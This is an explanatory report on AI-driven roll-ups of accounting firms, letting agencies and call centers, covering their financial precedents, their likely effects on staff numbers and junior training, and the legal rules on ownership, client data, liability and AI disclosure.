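Loizos based the argument partly on a survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks polished but that colleagues have to fix or redo. BetterUp Labs, which is part of a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. Of these, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and each case took about two hours to deal with, according to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting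 team morale, study finds* reported that respondents estimated 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop.

The best-known result is a cost of $186 a month, which the researchers calculated from respondents' salaries and their estimates of lost time. BetterUp calls this the cost "per employee", but the total for 10,000 employees would then be more than $22 million a year, and BetterUp estimates $9 million for a company of that size. The $9 million would make sense if only the 40% who received workslop bear the cost, which makes the average for all employees about $75 a month.

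The survey is weak evidence about AI roll-ups. It relied on people's memories, and it didn't subtract the time AI had saved. Nobody examined the documents, timed the repairs, or asked how much bad work colleagues produced before AI. BetterUp also has a commercial interest, since its infographic on the study presents its coaching platform as a way to solve the problem.

Taken at face value, the $186 cost is still fairly small, at about 3% of salary for someone paid $6,000 a month. That would reduce but not cancel the savings from a tool that cut preparation time by 31%. The cost of a bad memo is also a poor guide to the cost of a bad tax return. An accountant can check a wage figure against a form more easily than a manager can check an argument, but a missed error in a return may cost far more.

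Later evidence supports both halves of Loizos's dilemma. The 79 accounting firms that Choi and Xie studied closed their books 7.5 days sooner with AI, so corrections evidently didn't use up all the time it saved. In the 2026 tax tests at Columbia, though, the most consistent model made a key error in more than a third of returns, and someone has to find those errors. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both needed more people than they had planned for. The risk is greatest when a roll-up cuts jobs before measuring how much checking the work needs.

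Bhargava replied that failed AI projects at large companies support General Catalyst's approach. He argued that if any company could add AI with a consultant and an OpenAI contract, nobody would need specialist engineers inside the firms. That is a good reason to hire engineers, but it doesn't show that they succeed. AI projects at roll-ups could fail for the same reasons as those at large companies.

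### The stock market roll-ups of the 1990s

Investors also tried roll-ups in the 1990s, through roll-up IPOs (an initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public). A sponsor set up an empty company, chose its managers and signed up small firms in one industry. The company then listed on the stock market and merged with all the firms at the same moment. The Middle Market, a magazine about such deals, described the method as a form of arbitrage between private and public prices. It was a purer form of the multiple arbitrage in today's roll-ups, because the firms had never worked together when the public bought the shares.

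Shares in earlier roll-ups did badly. Brown, Dittmar and Servaes (2005), in *Corporate Governance, Incentives, and Industry Consolidations*, studied 47 roll-ups that listed between 1994 and 1998, in services, construction and wholesale trade. The companies operated about as well as others in their industries, but investors had paid share prices that assumed much better performance. Earnings generally fell far short of forecasts, according to the University of Michigan's *Consolidating companies do better if founders stay involved* (2004).

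Companies did better when the founders of the small firms kept shares and board seats. Each extra percentage point of founder ownership was associated with a long-run share return 1.9 points higher, and each extra point in founders' share of board seats with a return 2.8 points higher. The link to operating return on sales was much smaller, at 0.1 points for each point of ownership. Some of this may be selection, because founders who believed in a deal had more reason to keep their shares.

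1990s roll-ups in which sponsors held large stakes tended to have worse results. Brown and colleagues thought this was because the sponsors paid themselves too much. General Catalyst and Thrive Holdings have a similar role today, since they set up companies and fund them. But the 1990s sponsors could profit as soon as the public bought shares, whereas a venture investor that waits ten years for its money depends more on how the business does.

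Tiryakioglu, in *Industry consolidating IPOs*, compared 58 roll-up IPOs with 55 companies that had bought firms gradually before listing. Over three years, the roll-ups' shares lagged the market, while the gradual buyers' shares roughly matched it. The roll-ups' accounting results were not poor, which again suggests that the problem was the share price. Johnston and Madura (2002), in *The Performance of Roll‐Up Initial Public Offerings*, found that roll-up IPOs did less badly over the long run than other IPOs. Both findings can be true if IPOs in general did worse than the market.

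The 1990s roll-ups had no obvious way to run an accounting or construction firm much better than its rivals, and AI might provide one. But investors can still pay for the improvement in advance, as Thrive Holdings' investors appear to have done. Most AI roll-ups resemble Tiryakioglu's gradual buyers, which is in their favor. The findings on founders are more encouraging for Current, whose partners keep shares in their own firms, than for Numica, which buys from people who want to retire.

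### The companies that bought Amazon sellers

Around 2020, a group of roll-ups began buying small brands that sold through Amazon. Thrasio, the best known, raised more than $3 billion in equity and debt and bought over 200 brands. It filed for bankruptcy in February 2024 with a plan to cancel about $495 million of debt. Mascarenhas reported in *Blackstone-Founded E-Commerce ‘Roll-Up’ Firm Shuts Down* that Kite, a similar company that Blackstone founded, also shut down as online shopping slowed.

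These buyers had paid prices based on sales during the pandemic, when people shopped online far more than usual. Once demand returned to normal, they were left with debt and unsold stock, and better software couldn't have made up for overpaying. Accounting firms and letting agencies are safer in one respect, because they hold no stock and their clients come back every year. But an AI roll-up can still overpay if it mistakes a temporary profit margin for a lasting one, as Thrasio did with sales. Dwelly and Long Lake have both borrowed heavily, so they would have less time to recover from that mistake.

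A separate danger is buying companies faster than the buyer can combine them, which Capital and Clarity blamed for the collapse of Renovo Home Partners, a home improvement roll-up. AI may help by reading old records and moving them to a new system. But an AI roll-up also has more to combine, since an ordinary roll-up can let each firm keep its own way of working.

### Atrium, Bench and Robin AI

Some technology companies have run service firms themselves and failed. Atrium, a legal startup founded in 2017, employed lawyers alongside engineers and raised about $75 million before closing in 2020. Its chief executive, Justin Kan, told TechCrunch that it hadn't found a way to be more efficient than a traditional law firm. This is the cause of failure that AI is most likely to remove, because current models can draft and compare contracts in ways that Atrium's software could not.

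Robin AI had such models and still got into trouble. It sold contract software together with a team that reviewed contracts for clients. After layoffs and a failed attempt to raise money, it was reportedly near insolvency and sold the review team to the law firm Scissero, according to *Scissero Acquires Robin AI’s Managed Legal Services Amid Reported Insolvency Pressures*. Scissero evidently thought the team and its clients were worth having. The case may show that AI can make the work cheaper without bringing in enough work to cover a startup's costs, which is an argument for buying firms that already have clients.

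Bench, a Vancouver company, did bookkeeping for 12,000 small businesses with its own software and staff. It shut down without warning in December 2024, after its lender reportedly called in its loans. Mascarenhas, in *Accounting Startup’s Sudden Shutdown Adds to Fintech Woes*, described a publisher who learned of the shutdown by email and couldn't open her loan statements or tax returns. AI could have lowered Bench's costs, but a company that depends on lenders or new investment can still run out of money before its software pays off. An AI roll-up has some protection from this because the firms it buys are usually already profitable.

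### Why Constellation Software lasted

Constellation Software, the Canadian company that several AI roll-ups cite as a model, has been buying small software firms since 1995. It listed in Toronto in 2006 at C$17 a share, and by mid-2025 a share cost more than C$4,000. In June 2026, Juniper Group (2026), one of Constellation's operating groups, completed the purchase of Deem, which makes software for booking business trips.

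Constellation's method explains much of this. It buys firms whose customers rarely switch, pays modest prices and funds most purchases from the cash its firms produce. It keeps the firms permanently, so it doesn't need a buyer who will pay a higher multiple. AI roll-ups can copy all of that if they are patient and other bidders don't push prices up.

Constellation is a weaker precedent than it seems because it buys software companies, which can grow more cheaply than service firms, and mostly leaves them to run themselves. Current, Dwelly and Long Lake plan to move the firms they buy onto shared systems and change how people work. Constellation's record shows that buying and keeping small firms can pay very well, but it did not attempt these changes, which are the hardest part of the AI roll-up plan. In June 2026, The Next Web's *An ‘anti-private-equity’ startup raised $225M to buy Main Street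 software* called the AI roll-up plan "largely untested over time". The article is about Beacon, which buys small software companies as Constellation does.

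## What happens to the people who work there?

Buyers usually say that staff will keep their jobs, do less routine work and have more time for clients. At Numica, the accountants clients already deal with stay, and Gioino reported that most owners who sell also stay on part-time. Srinivasan and colleagues described the hours Tax AI saves as time for client work and growth. These statements describe what happens soon after a purchase or during one tax season, and they don't commit the buyers to employing a certain number of people later.

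Other statements suggest that the firms will need fewer people. PYMNTS wrote that AI roll-ups don't buy firms to cut costs, but also that AI "replaces the work itself." It also quoted Dwelly: "We assume AI should be able to do every operational task." PYMNTS's two claims can both be true only if the firms find other work for the people whose tasks AI takes over.

### What the companies have published about jobs

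No AI roll-up has published enough to show whether the firms it bought now employ more or fewer people.

| Company | What is public about its staff | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Current | More than 2,000 employees in mid-2026, delivery teams in India and the Philippines | Staff at each firm before and after purchase, split between the US and abroad |
| Shield | AI sorts tickets and helps engineers solve them | Any headcount |
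| Crescendo | Gained 3,000 PartnerHero staff in October 2024 | How many are still there |
| Dwelly | Close to 300 employees in February 2026, and later adverts for negotiators and managers | Staff at each agency before and after purchase |
| Titan | Bought RFA in 2025 | Any headcount at RFA |
| Long Lake | Association staff 25–30% more productive by August 2025 | Whether their number changed |

None of the six has published figures on layoffs, resignations, or pay before and after a purchase. Amex GBT's chief executive, whose departure got the most coverage, left to join Long Lake itself.

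Total headcount is a poor substitute for these figures because every purchase adds people. Suppose a roll-up owns ten firms with 70 employees each, cuts ten jobs at every firm, and then buys three more firms of the same size. It now employs 810 people instead of 700, even though it cut 100 jobs. Dwelly's job adverts have a similar weakness, since some of the new employees may be replacing people who left.

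### How much extra work would keep everyone busy?

Matt Sigelman, who runs the Burning Glass Institute, a US labor research group, argued in Stanford Social Innovation Review that AI automates tasks rather than whole jobs. He thinks the effect on jobs depends on whether employers find more work for people to do or "take the savings."

If each job takes a third less time, the same staff can do 50% more work. A firm that wins 50% more work therefore still needs all of them. If its work grows by only 10%, it needs about 27% fewer working hours:

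hours needed = (1 + growth in work) × (1 − share of time saved) = 1.10 × 0.67 = 0.73

The table applies this formula to two kinds of firm. The accounting column uses the earlier estimate that a 31% cut in preparation time would free about 19% of an accountant's total hours. The call center column assumes that AI handles 70% of contacts and that all contacts take the same amount of time. In practice, people would be left with the harder calls, so their hours would fall by less than 70%.

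| Growth in work | Accounting, 19% of time saved | Any firm, a third of time saved | Call center, AI handles 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −19% | −33% | −70% |
| 10% | −11% | −27% | −67% |
| 25% | +1% | −17% | −63% |
| 50% | +22% | 0% | −55% |

To keep all its staff busy as AI lets each person handle more work, a firm has to find new clients or services, because any firm it buys brings staff who need work too. If Dwelly's managers do go from managing 100 properties each to 300, an agency has to triple its properties to keep them all busy.

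### Accounting firms can keep their promise for a while

An accounting firm in the table needs about 23% more work to keep everyone fully occupied. That is realistic for a firm that turns clients away because it can't hire enough accountants. The firm could also use the time saved to shorten hours. If accountants work 55 hours a week in tax season, a 19% cut brings them down to about 45, and nobody has to leave. Staff would welcome this, but the buyer would earn little from it.

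Some of the remaining reduction can come from retirements. With 10% more work, the firm still needs 11% fewer hours. It could avoid layoffs if about one in nine employees left during the year and it replaced none of them.

The promise becomes harder to keep as AI takes over more of the work. Thrive Holdings and OpenAI are already using the design of Tax AI as a model for bookkeeping and audit tools. If AI saved 31% of all its accountants' hours, a firm would need 45% more work to keep them busy. One firm might win that work from its competitors, but all firms can't do so at once. Across the profession, the extra work would have to come from clients buying advice they don't buy now.

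Seasonal and offshore workers may lose work before the local accountants do. Firms often hire extra preparers for tax season, and they can hire fewer the next year. Current's teams in India and the Philippines could also lose work if they do the document work that Tax AI automates. Current could then keep every accountant its US clients know and still employ fewer people. But the offshore teams could also grow, because AI that checks and organizes files could make it easier to send work abroad.

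### Call centers can shrink without layoffs

Call centers have less room to grow. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, a post on an online forum, argues that AI will handle calls for pennies each, compared with $2 to $10 for a person, and that the lower cost won't create many more calls.

The amount of work can grow. At the telecom company that General Catalyst described, the number of resolved calls tripled once customers could get through. But if AI handles 70% of contacts, a call center needs more than three times as many contacts to keep its staff equally busy. Crescendo could get those contacts by winning clients from other call centers, whose employees would then have less to do.

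A call center can shrink without laying anyone off, because many of its workers leave each year anyway. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts yearly turnover in the US at 30% to 45%. Suppose a call center has 3,000 employees, as PartnerHero did, and AI leaves enough work for 900. If it stopped hiring, it would get down to that size in about two years at 45% turnover, or about three and a half years at 30%. It would probably take somewhat longer, because people who have stayed for years are less likely to quit.

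The decline so far has been much slower than in this example. The same magazine reports that the number of US customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000. Worldwide, call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). In the firm's data, which start in 2009, employment had never fallen year over year until the latest eight quarters, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

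Revelio found some evidence that AI is part of the cause. In middle-income countries, call center jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT came out. They then stalled or declined while other white-collar jobs kept growing, and a general slowdown would have affected both. The data cover all call centers, so we can't tell from them whether call centers owned by AI roll-ups have cut more jobs than others. Large operators that aren't AI roll-ups are pursuing similar savings. TP wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of TaskUs has said that AI agents could reduce the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

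Former call center workers in these countries often end up in worse jobs. Of those who change jobs, 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay. Even those who leave voluntarily may be worse off than people who left five years ago, because there are fewer similar jobs to return to.

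Other reports show jobs growing in the countries that do outsourced work. In August, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call center employment was still rising fast. The Philippine outsourcing industry is also growing, and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That total includes IT and back-office work, which may explain part of the disagreement with Revelio. Some countries can also gain jobs while the world total falls, if companies move calls out of richer countries faster than AI takes them over.

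### Who owns the firm matters

Any owner can use AI to cut jobs. The partners of an independent accounting firm could buy software from Basis, employ fewer people and keep the savings. But an AI roll-up may have paid more for a firm because it expected such savings, which makes it harder to avoid cutting jobs.

In the earlier invented example, ten firms spend $30 million a year on staff who do client work. If each employee costs $100,000, that is 300 people. To double the firms' profit by cutting only these jobs, the buyer has to remove 75 of them. It could also keep everyone, hold other costs steady and raise revenue by 15%, from $50 million to $57.5 million.

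A buyer that paid 5 times EBITDA can choose between these plans or combine them, because the group is worth the purchase price even if profit stays the same. A buyer that paid 10 times EBITDA, as in the earlier bidding example, needs profit to double just to get its money back, so it has to cut the 75 jobs if revenue doesn't grow. Debt adds to the pressure, since lenders won't wait for employees to retire. A permanent owner with little debt, which Thrive Holdings may be, has a better chance of reducing staff slowly.

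How owners and staff split any savings also depends on how easy the staff are to replace. An experienced accountant can threaten to leave for a competitor and take clients with them, so a buyer may have to share some of the savings through higher pay. A call center agent has much less bargaining power.

The best argument for AI roll-ups is that many of the jobs at the firms they buy were already at risk. If an owner retires and nobody buys the practice, it closes. Speaking of clients, Numica's Slava Orekoff told Gioino, "If your CPA is retiring, you are left," and the same is true of employees. If a practice has eight employees and a roll-up later needs only six, two jobs disappear, but all eight would have disappeared if the practice had closed.

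The gain is probably smaller than six jobs, because the clients would still need tax returns, and the firms that took them on might hire some of the eight. The accountants would find work more easily than the receptionist. Another local firm might also have bought the practice and kept everyone. The number of jobs saved therefore depends on how many of these practices would otherwise have closed, which buyers haven't shown.

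Jobs are also at risk in firms that stay open without AI. If competitors use AI to lower their fees, a practice that can't match them will lose clients and eventually staff. A roll-up that employs 20% fewer people may still keep more jobs than a practice that goes out of business. But the roll-up's lower prices could also be the reason the other practice closes, so job changes at the bought firms are only part of the effect on employment.

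### Jobs after private equity buyouts

AI roll-ups are too new for a proper study of employment, but economists have studied jobs at thousands of companies that private equity funds bought. *Private Equity and Employment* (Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2011) followed 3,200 US companies with 150,000 workplaces that funds acquired between 1980 and 2005. It compared them with companies of similar size, age, industry and previous growth that no fund had bought. Without this comparison, a recession or a decline in one industry could look like an effect of the purchase.

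Five years after a buyout, employment at the existing workplaces was 6% lower than in the comparison group. The bought-out companies also opened and bought more new workplaces than the comparison group did. Once the economists counted these, along with closures and sales, the net loss over two years was less than 1% of the original jobs. The 6% figure is more relevant to someone whose firm has just been sold, because a job in a newly bought office in another state is of little use to them. The losses were mainly in services and retail, and at companies that had been listed on the stock market.

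A later paper by much of the same team, *The (Heterogenous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (2019), included deals up to 2013. Over two years, employment fell by 13% relative to similar firms when a fund bought a listed company, but rose by 13% when it bought a privately held one. A private company often sells because it needs money to expand, whereas a fund that buys a listed company may be looking to cut costs.

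Nearly all the firms that Current, Dwelly and Numica buy are privately held, so the later result is encouraging for their staff. Amex GBT was a listed service company, so it belongs to the group with the worst record. In the same paper, job growth was also weaker at companies bought by private equity groups that had rapidly increased their dealmaking, and at companies that faced tighter credit after the purchase. Both are risks for AI roll-ups, which are buying quickly and in some cases with a lot of debt.

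These studies are most useful as a rough guide to how a change of owner alone affects jobs. They can't predict what AI roll-ups will do, because the funds in them had no software that could prepare a tax return or answer a customer's call. Many of the companies were also much larger than a local accounting practice. If an AI roll-up's plan works, automation will reduce the need for staff, in addition to any effect of the new owner.

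### Jobs that never get advertised

If AI roll-ups reduce staff by not replacing people who leave, the loss won't appear in layoff figures. This may already be happening across the US economy. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported a November estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that a former US commerce secretary helped found. It found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers said that most of the missing workers had never been hired, rather than laid off.

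The size of the gap depends heavily on which years are used to project the trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated a gap twice as large. He extended the trend from 2015 to 2019, when these jobs grew by a steady 1.9% a year. That period leaves out the 2008 financial crisis, so its trend predicts more jobs. The two estimates also seem to count somewhat different groups of jobs.

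Both papers attribute more of the gap to slow hiring than to layoffs, but neither shows how much of it AI caused. The November researchers also pointed to higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic. AI roll-ups can't account for much of the gap. Even if Current had never hired any of its 2,000 employees, those jobs would make up about 0.1% of the 1.5 million gap.

### How will junior staff learn?

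Slow hiring affects people at the start of their careers most. Irwin and Brown reported that in industries where many companies use AI, the share of job adverts for entry-level jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. They found that the share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

Employers give a more cheerful account. Strada, a US research institute, surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders for *Entry-level hiring in the AI era*. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had reduced it, according to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The survey appears to count employers rather than jobs, so one large company's cuts could outweigh small increases at many others.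 Employers that have "explored" AI may also have automated very little.

In accounting, fewer students may want these jobs. Numica's head of operations told Orekoff that a regional firm where she once worked used to get about 150 student interns a year from a partner university and now gets fewer than 60. This is one person's account of one firm, but it fits the fall in accounting degrees. If it is typical, Tax AI may be doing work that firms could no longer find juniors to do.

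Training is still a problem. A junior accountant who enters the figures from hundreds of tax returns learns what a normal return looks like and, from a senior colleague's corrections, what to watch for. With Tax AI, the junior starts from a finished draft and has to spot mistakes without that practice. Junior staff in Choi and Xie's study often accepted the AI's doubtful entries, which suggests that this is difficult.

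Employers are also expecting more of new staff. The Business-Higher Education Forum's *AI's Impact on Early Talent* found that a common entry-level job in tax and audit now involves fewer routine tasks and more advanced ones. It also reported that 77% of entry-level workers are expected to perform at a higher level because of AI, even though they have fewer chances to develop their skills.

AI could also help train them, as it helped the newest agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer support. But those agents still talked to customers themselves, which they wouldn't do if AI handled the whole call.

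Current already has good material for teaching juniors to review returns. A junior could check one of Tax AI's stored drafts, then compare the result with an experienced accountant's changes. Juniors could also prepare some returns by hand before seeing the AI's version. If each spent 100 hours a year on these exercises at $40 an hour, this would cost $4,000 per person, plus the time of the accountants who teach them.

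A fund that plans to sell a firm in four years has little reason to pay for training juniors, because the next owner would get most of the benefit. An owner that intends to keep the firm will eventually need to replace its senior reviewers. Current and Numica haven't published how many juniors they hire or how they train them.

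## What can go wrong for clients, and which rules apply?

When an accountant sells their firm to an AI roll-up, clients usually keep the same contact and the firm keeps its name. But it has a new owner, and software starts to read clients' documents. Most of the rules that protect clients were written before AI roll-ups existed, and some fit them badly.

### Who may own an accounting firm?

US states allow only licensed CPA firms to perform audits because banks and investors rely on auditors' opinions. Nearly everywhere, CPAs must hold a majority of such a firm's shares and votes. At least 44 states and territories also require any other owners to be people who work in the business, which rules out a fund, according to *Alternative Practice Structures & Private Equity* (2025) from NASBA, the association of the state boards that license CPAs. Hawaii allows only CPAs as owners, yet Current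 has a partner firm, Accuity, in Honolulu.

Investors work within these limits by using an alternative practice structure, which splits a firm in two. CWDL, a San Diego firm that serves mortgage companies and Arizona public bodies, did this when it joined Current (then called Crete) and changed its name to Advisent:

1. The firm put its audits, and other work in which accountants vouch for a client's information, into Advisent Assurance LLP. CPAs must own most of this company.
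2. It put tax and consulting into Advisent LLC, which investors can own. Advisent didn't announce who holds the shares, but Crete usually bought a majority and left the founders a minority.
3. In this kind of structure, the tax and consulting company normally agrees to supply the audit company with staff, computers and office services.
4. Both companies serve clients under the Advisent name.

The third step worries regulators most. NASBA (2026) doubted that an audit firm can act independently if it has no employees and "leases" even its partners from a company that also sets their pay. An auditor might hesitate to upset a profitable tax client for fear of a smaller bonus, even if no investor mentions it. The Trusted Professional, published by the New York state society of CPAs, reported that leasing also makes it harder for state boards to check that CPAs still own 51% of the audit firm.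 It quoted Haley Lyons, chair of Oregon's board, calling private equity "a very profit-driven, short-term ownership structure." Thrive Holdings can answer the complaint about short-term ownership, but a permanent owner can also influence auditors' pay.

CalCPA, California's society of CPAs, says outside investment helps firms modernize, buy technology and solve succession problems. This helps clients whose accountant would otherwise have closed. But these benefits come mainly from the money, which stricter rules on auditors' pay wouldn't necessarily keep out.

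### How the independence rules are changing

Regulators also worry about investors who own part of both the auditor's business and the company it audits. Suppose an investor owns 30% of Advisent LLC and 30% of a mortgage lender that wants Advisent Assurance as its auditor. In December 2025, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) published draft rules that could have allowed this audit if the stake in Advisent LLC was too small to be material to the investor. NASBA objected that a large investor could own 49% of a company like Advisent LLC and still escape the restriction, because few single investments are material to an investor that size. It proposed that if an investor's stake exceeded 5%, the audit firm couldn't do this work for the investor or other companies in the investor's structure.

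The AICPA's ethics committee received 81 comment letters and rewrote the draft in August 2026, according to NASBA. The new version bars the audit if an investor has significant influence over both companies, however small the investment is to that investor. US accounting standards presume significant influence at 20% of the voting stock, so the investor in the example would now prevent the audit. An investor with 10% and no other influence would not, although NASBA's limit would cover that investor.

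The committee also discussed barring audit clients from investing in their auditor's firm, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PEEC to continue discussions on alternative practice structures*. By 3 November the AICPA was asking for comments on the revised guidance (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Revised Ethics Guidance for Alternative Practice Structures*). The planned comment period is 120 days, so final rules are unlikely before spring 2027. They should then spread quickly, because at least 37 state boards have adopted the AICPA's code in whole or in part.

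Audit firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants check their work. Since the end of February 2026, a national AICPA committee has had to administer these reviews for firms with alternative practice structures. The AICPA expects to need this measure for no more than a year, according to OSCPA's *National PRC Administration Requirement Update Announced* (2026).

States have moved more slowly. Oregon and Virginia were exploring rule changes in 2025, according to CLEAR's *Private-equity ownership of accounting firms poses challenges for state boards*. California's accountancy board took the position that CPAs must make the final day-to-day decisions at licensed firms and that firms should tell consumers more about their structure, according to the University of San Diego's *California Board of Accountancy Kicks Off 2026 with New Leadership, Policy Actions* (2026).

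Law firms face a stricter ownership rule than other service firms do in most of the US, where nearly every state bars people who aren't lawyers from owning part of a law firm or sharing its fees. Arizona dropped this ban in 2021, and England and Wales have licensed law firms with outside owners for more than a decade. Where the ban remains, investors can own a separate company that supplies a law firm with software and office staff, an arrangement much like Advisent's split. New York keeps the ban, so when Manifest bought an immigration practice there, it presumably had to leave the legal work in a firm owned by lawyers.

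### What clients agree to and what they aren't told

Numica tells clients when it buys their accountant's firm, and many states require their consent. Orekoff told Gioino that consent letters went out two hours after Numica's most recent purchase closed. A client who objects can therefore take their records elsewhere but can't stop the sale. Under the AICPA's code, an accountant who sells a practice and keeps no stake must ask clients before transferring their files, but can presume they agree if they don't answer within 90 days, unless the law forbids it.

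Clients generally don't learn how much of the work AI does. Orekoff defended this by asking, "Do you care if a calculator or Excel was used to make calculations?" The defense is reasonable up to a point, because accountants have never listed their tools for clients and a CPA still reviews and signs the final work.

But unlike a calculator, which only adds up the numbers an accountant gives it, Numica's software classifies payments by what they were for. If it misclassifies one, the total still adds up but the tax bill may be wrong. Orekoff also conceded that some clients might leave if they knew about the AI. This gives Numica a commercial reason not to tell them, but it also suggests that some clients would want to know.

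The AICPA's code comes close to requiring firms to disclose their use of AI. Under it, accountants should inform clients before giving confidential information to an outside service provider, except for administrative support such as software hosting. An AI model that drafts a tax return seems to do more than administrative support. But software that belongs to the firm's owner may not count as an outside provider, in which case the rule would cover only a separate company whose model the owner rents. A firm could remove this uncertainty for clients by adding a few lines to its engagement letter that name the tasks AI does, the companies that receive the client's records, and the person who checks the result.

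### Can a firm use tax returns to improve its software?

Section 7216 of the US tax code makes it a crime for tax preparers to knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's tax information, or use it for anything except preparing returns, unless the client consents or an exception applies. The usual maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. The regulations also treat companies that develop tax software as preparers.

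One exception lets preparers share information with contractors who program, test or repair tax software. The contractors may receive only what they need for that job, and the preparer must make sure they get a written warning about the penalties. The table shows how these rules apply to the ways a roll-up might use a tax return.

| Use of a client's return | Likely position under section 7216 |
|---|---|
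| Tax AI drafts that client's own return | Allowed, as part of preparing it |
| Engineers use the corrected return to test and repair Tax AI | Probably allowed, under the software exception |
| An AI developer uses it to train a general-purpose model | Probably needs the client's consent |
| Staff in India or the Philippines work on it | Needs the client's consent |

The second row describes how Current improves Tax AI. The regulations date from 2008, before tax software could improve itself in this way, so it is uncertain how much the exception covers. It fits best when engineers use a few returns to fix a fault in the tax product, and less well if the same returns help a developer build models for other customers. Removing names wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the definition of tax return information includes even some anonymous statistics.

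Srinivasan and colleagues wrote that engineers from OpenAI and Thrive Holdings work with "production data" from inside the firms, "not as a vendor but as partners." Srinivasan and colleagues didn't mention client consent or whether the data stay within Tax AI. Current may have obtained consent, or the exception may make it unnecessary. The law depends on what the engineers do with the data, so calling them partners doesn't make either possibility more likely.

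When consent is required, it must be in writing and identify the purpose and the recipient. A preparer generally can't refuse to do a return because the client withholds consent. Clients of a Current firm can therefore ask whether their return will go abroad or help train a model, and in most cases they can say no without losing their accountant.

### Who pays for a wrong return?

Suppose Tax AI misses $10,000 of rental income, the accountant doesn't notice, and the client's tax rate is 22%. The client owes the missing $2,200 plus interest. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may add a penalty of 20%, or $440, but clients can often avoid it by showing that they gave a competent professional all the facts and relied on the result in good faith.

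The client can also sue the accountant's firm for negligence under state law. If the claim succeeds, the client might recover the penalty, the cost of correcting the return and, in some states, the interest, but usually not the $2,200, which the client owed all along.

The IRS can separately penalize the accountant. It treats the person with primary responsibility for a return's accuracy as the preparer who must sign it. An unreasonable position can cost that person $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is greater, and the penalty is higher for reckless or willful conduct. Blaming the software is unlikely to help. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court rejected that excuse from a taxpayer who had used a tax program, and an accountant who signs without checking would have an even weaker case.

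An independent firm could try to recover its losses from the company that sold it the software, although contracts usually limit such claims. A Current firm would be claiming against its own owner's group. The client therefore depends on the firm's assets and insurance, and has good reason to ask which of the two companies in an alternative practice structure signs the contract.

The structure also weakens oversight. State boards can discipline a CPA for poor tax work, but the company that prepares the returns usually has no CPA firm license for them to revoke. The NewsLink Group (2025) quoted a regulator who expected callers to be confused about why the board could help with a bad audit but not a bad tax return. The regulator added that few clients will read a disclosure at the bottom of a web page that explains the difference.

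### Rent money and the choice of tenants

Dwelly's agencies handle money that belongs to landlords and tenants. If they collected all the rent on the properties they managed in the summer of 2026, about £29 million a month would pass through them. In England, letting agents who hold such money must keep it in a separate client account, so Dwelly's lenders should have no claim on a landlord's rent if the company can't repay its loans. These agents must also belong to a protection scheme, which compensates clients if the agent misuses their money or fails. Letting agents must also join a redress scheme, which handles complaints that the agency doesn't resolve.

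Using AI to choose tenants also risks discrimination. The Equality Act 2010 bars landlords and agents from discriminating by race, disability and several other characteristics. In England, the Renters' Rights Act has also barred them since May 2026 from rejecting applicants because they have children or receive benefits. An AI that scores applications could discriminate indirectly, for instance by marking down part-time income. The agency would be responsible even if nobody there intended to discriminate.

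In the US, for example, rental applicants sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, over a score that they said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. The score relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers, which would have paid much of the rent. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless independent experts had validated the score.

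UK data protection law also covers decisions that software makes alone. It used to prohibit most of those that seriously affected someone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows companies to make many such decisions if they tell the person, let them contest the result and offer a review by a human.

At Dwelly, staff choose most of the applications that landlords see, and AI apparently chooses the rest. The landlord's final choice doesn't protect an applicant the AI left out, because the landlord never sees that application. Lawyers could disagree about whether losing one flat is serious enough for the rules to apply. Staff approval doesn't settle whether they apply, because human involvement has to be meaningful, and someone who approves a list with one click may not have looked at the applicants left off it.

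### Must callers know they are talking to AI?

Since August 2026, the European Union has required companies to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. The US has no general federal rule requiring companies to tell people who phone them that they are talking to AI. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that limits on robocalls cover AI voices, but those limits apply to calls a company makes, not calls it receives. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would require companies to disclose AI at the start of a customer service call and transfer callers to a person in the US on request.

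State laws vary:

- Maine requires disclosure if a reasonable consumer could mistake the AI for a person.
- Utah generally requires companies to admit to using AI when a customer clearly asks.
- California's bot law covers deception online to sell something or influence a vote, so it doesn't reach an ordinary call to a help line.

A company like Crescendo, whose clients have customers in many states, would find it simplest to tell everyone when they are talking to a bot. But the more serious complaint about customer service bots is that callers can't reach a person, and disclosure alone doesn't fix that.

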